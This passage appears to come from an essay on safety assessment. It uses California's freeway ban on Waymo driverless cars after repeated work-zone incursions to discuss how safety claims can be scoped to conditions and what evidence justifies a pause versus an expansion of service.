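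Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incursions into work zones and a video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers only freeways, so Waymo could keep running driverless cars on city streets.

The department could separate the two permissions because freeways and city streets are easy to tell apart. Failure rates can be separated the same way. Waymo's published injury rates, discussed earlier, cover only surface streets, so the freeway incidents don't change them. But city streets have construction closures too, so if the cars entered the freeway closure because they misread cones or barriers, the same fault could affect street driving. An assessor would need to check for that fault before leaving the street claim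 unchanged.

The restriction is also much broader than the condition that caused most of the trouble. Banning the cars only from construction closures on freeways would have been little use, because they were already supposed to stay out of closures and had failed to do so. A claim can exclude a condition only if the robot, or someone supervising it, can reliably avoid it. If tote robots can't detect wet patches, for example, the operator may have to close every aisle where the floor is sometimes wet.

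The department also acted without waiting for a statistically reliable crash rate. The three cars in one closure may have shared a cause, so a rate calculation might count them as a single incident. One incident would be poor evidence for an exact rate, but it showed that the cars could fail to recognise a closure.

The incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area also affected other places. The ban includes freeways around Los Angeles, and Waymo paused its freeway service across the country. The service had run in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A pause can reasonably require less evidence than an expansion, because a fault seen in one city may exist in the others if the cars run similar software, and problems elsewhere can't be ruled out by one city's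 good record.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists continues, so Waymo can still collect evidence on freeways. Those tests will need to include construction closures, since ordinary freeway miles would be weak evidence that the cars now recognise closures.
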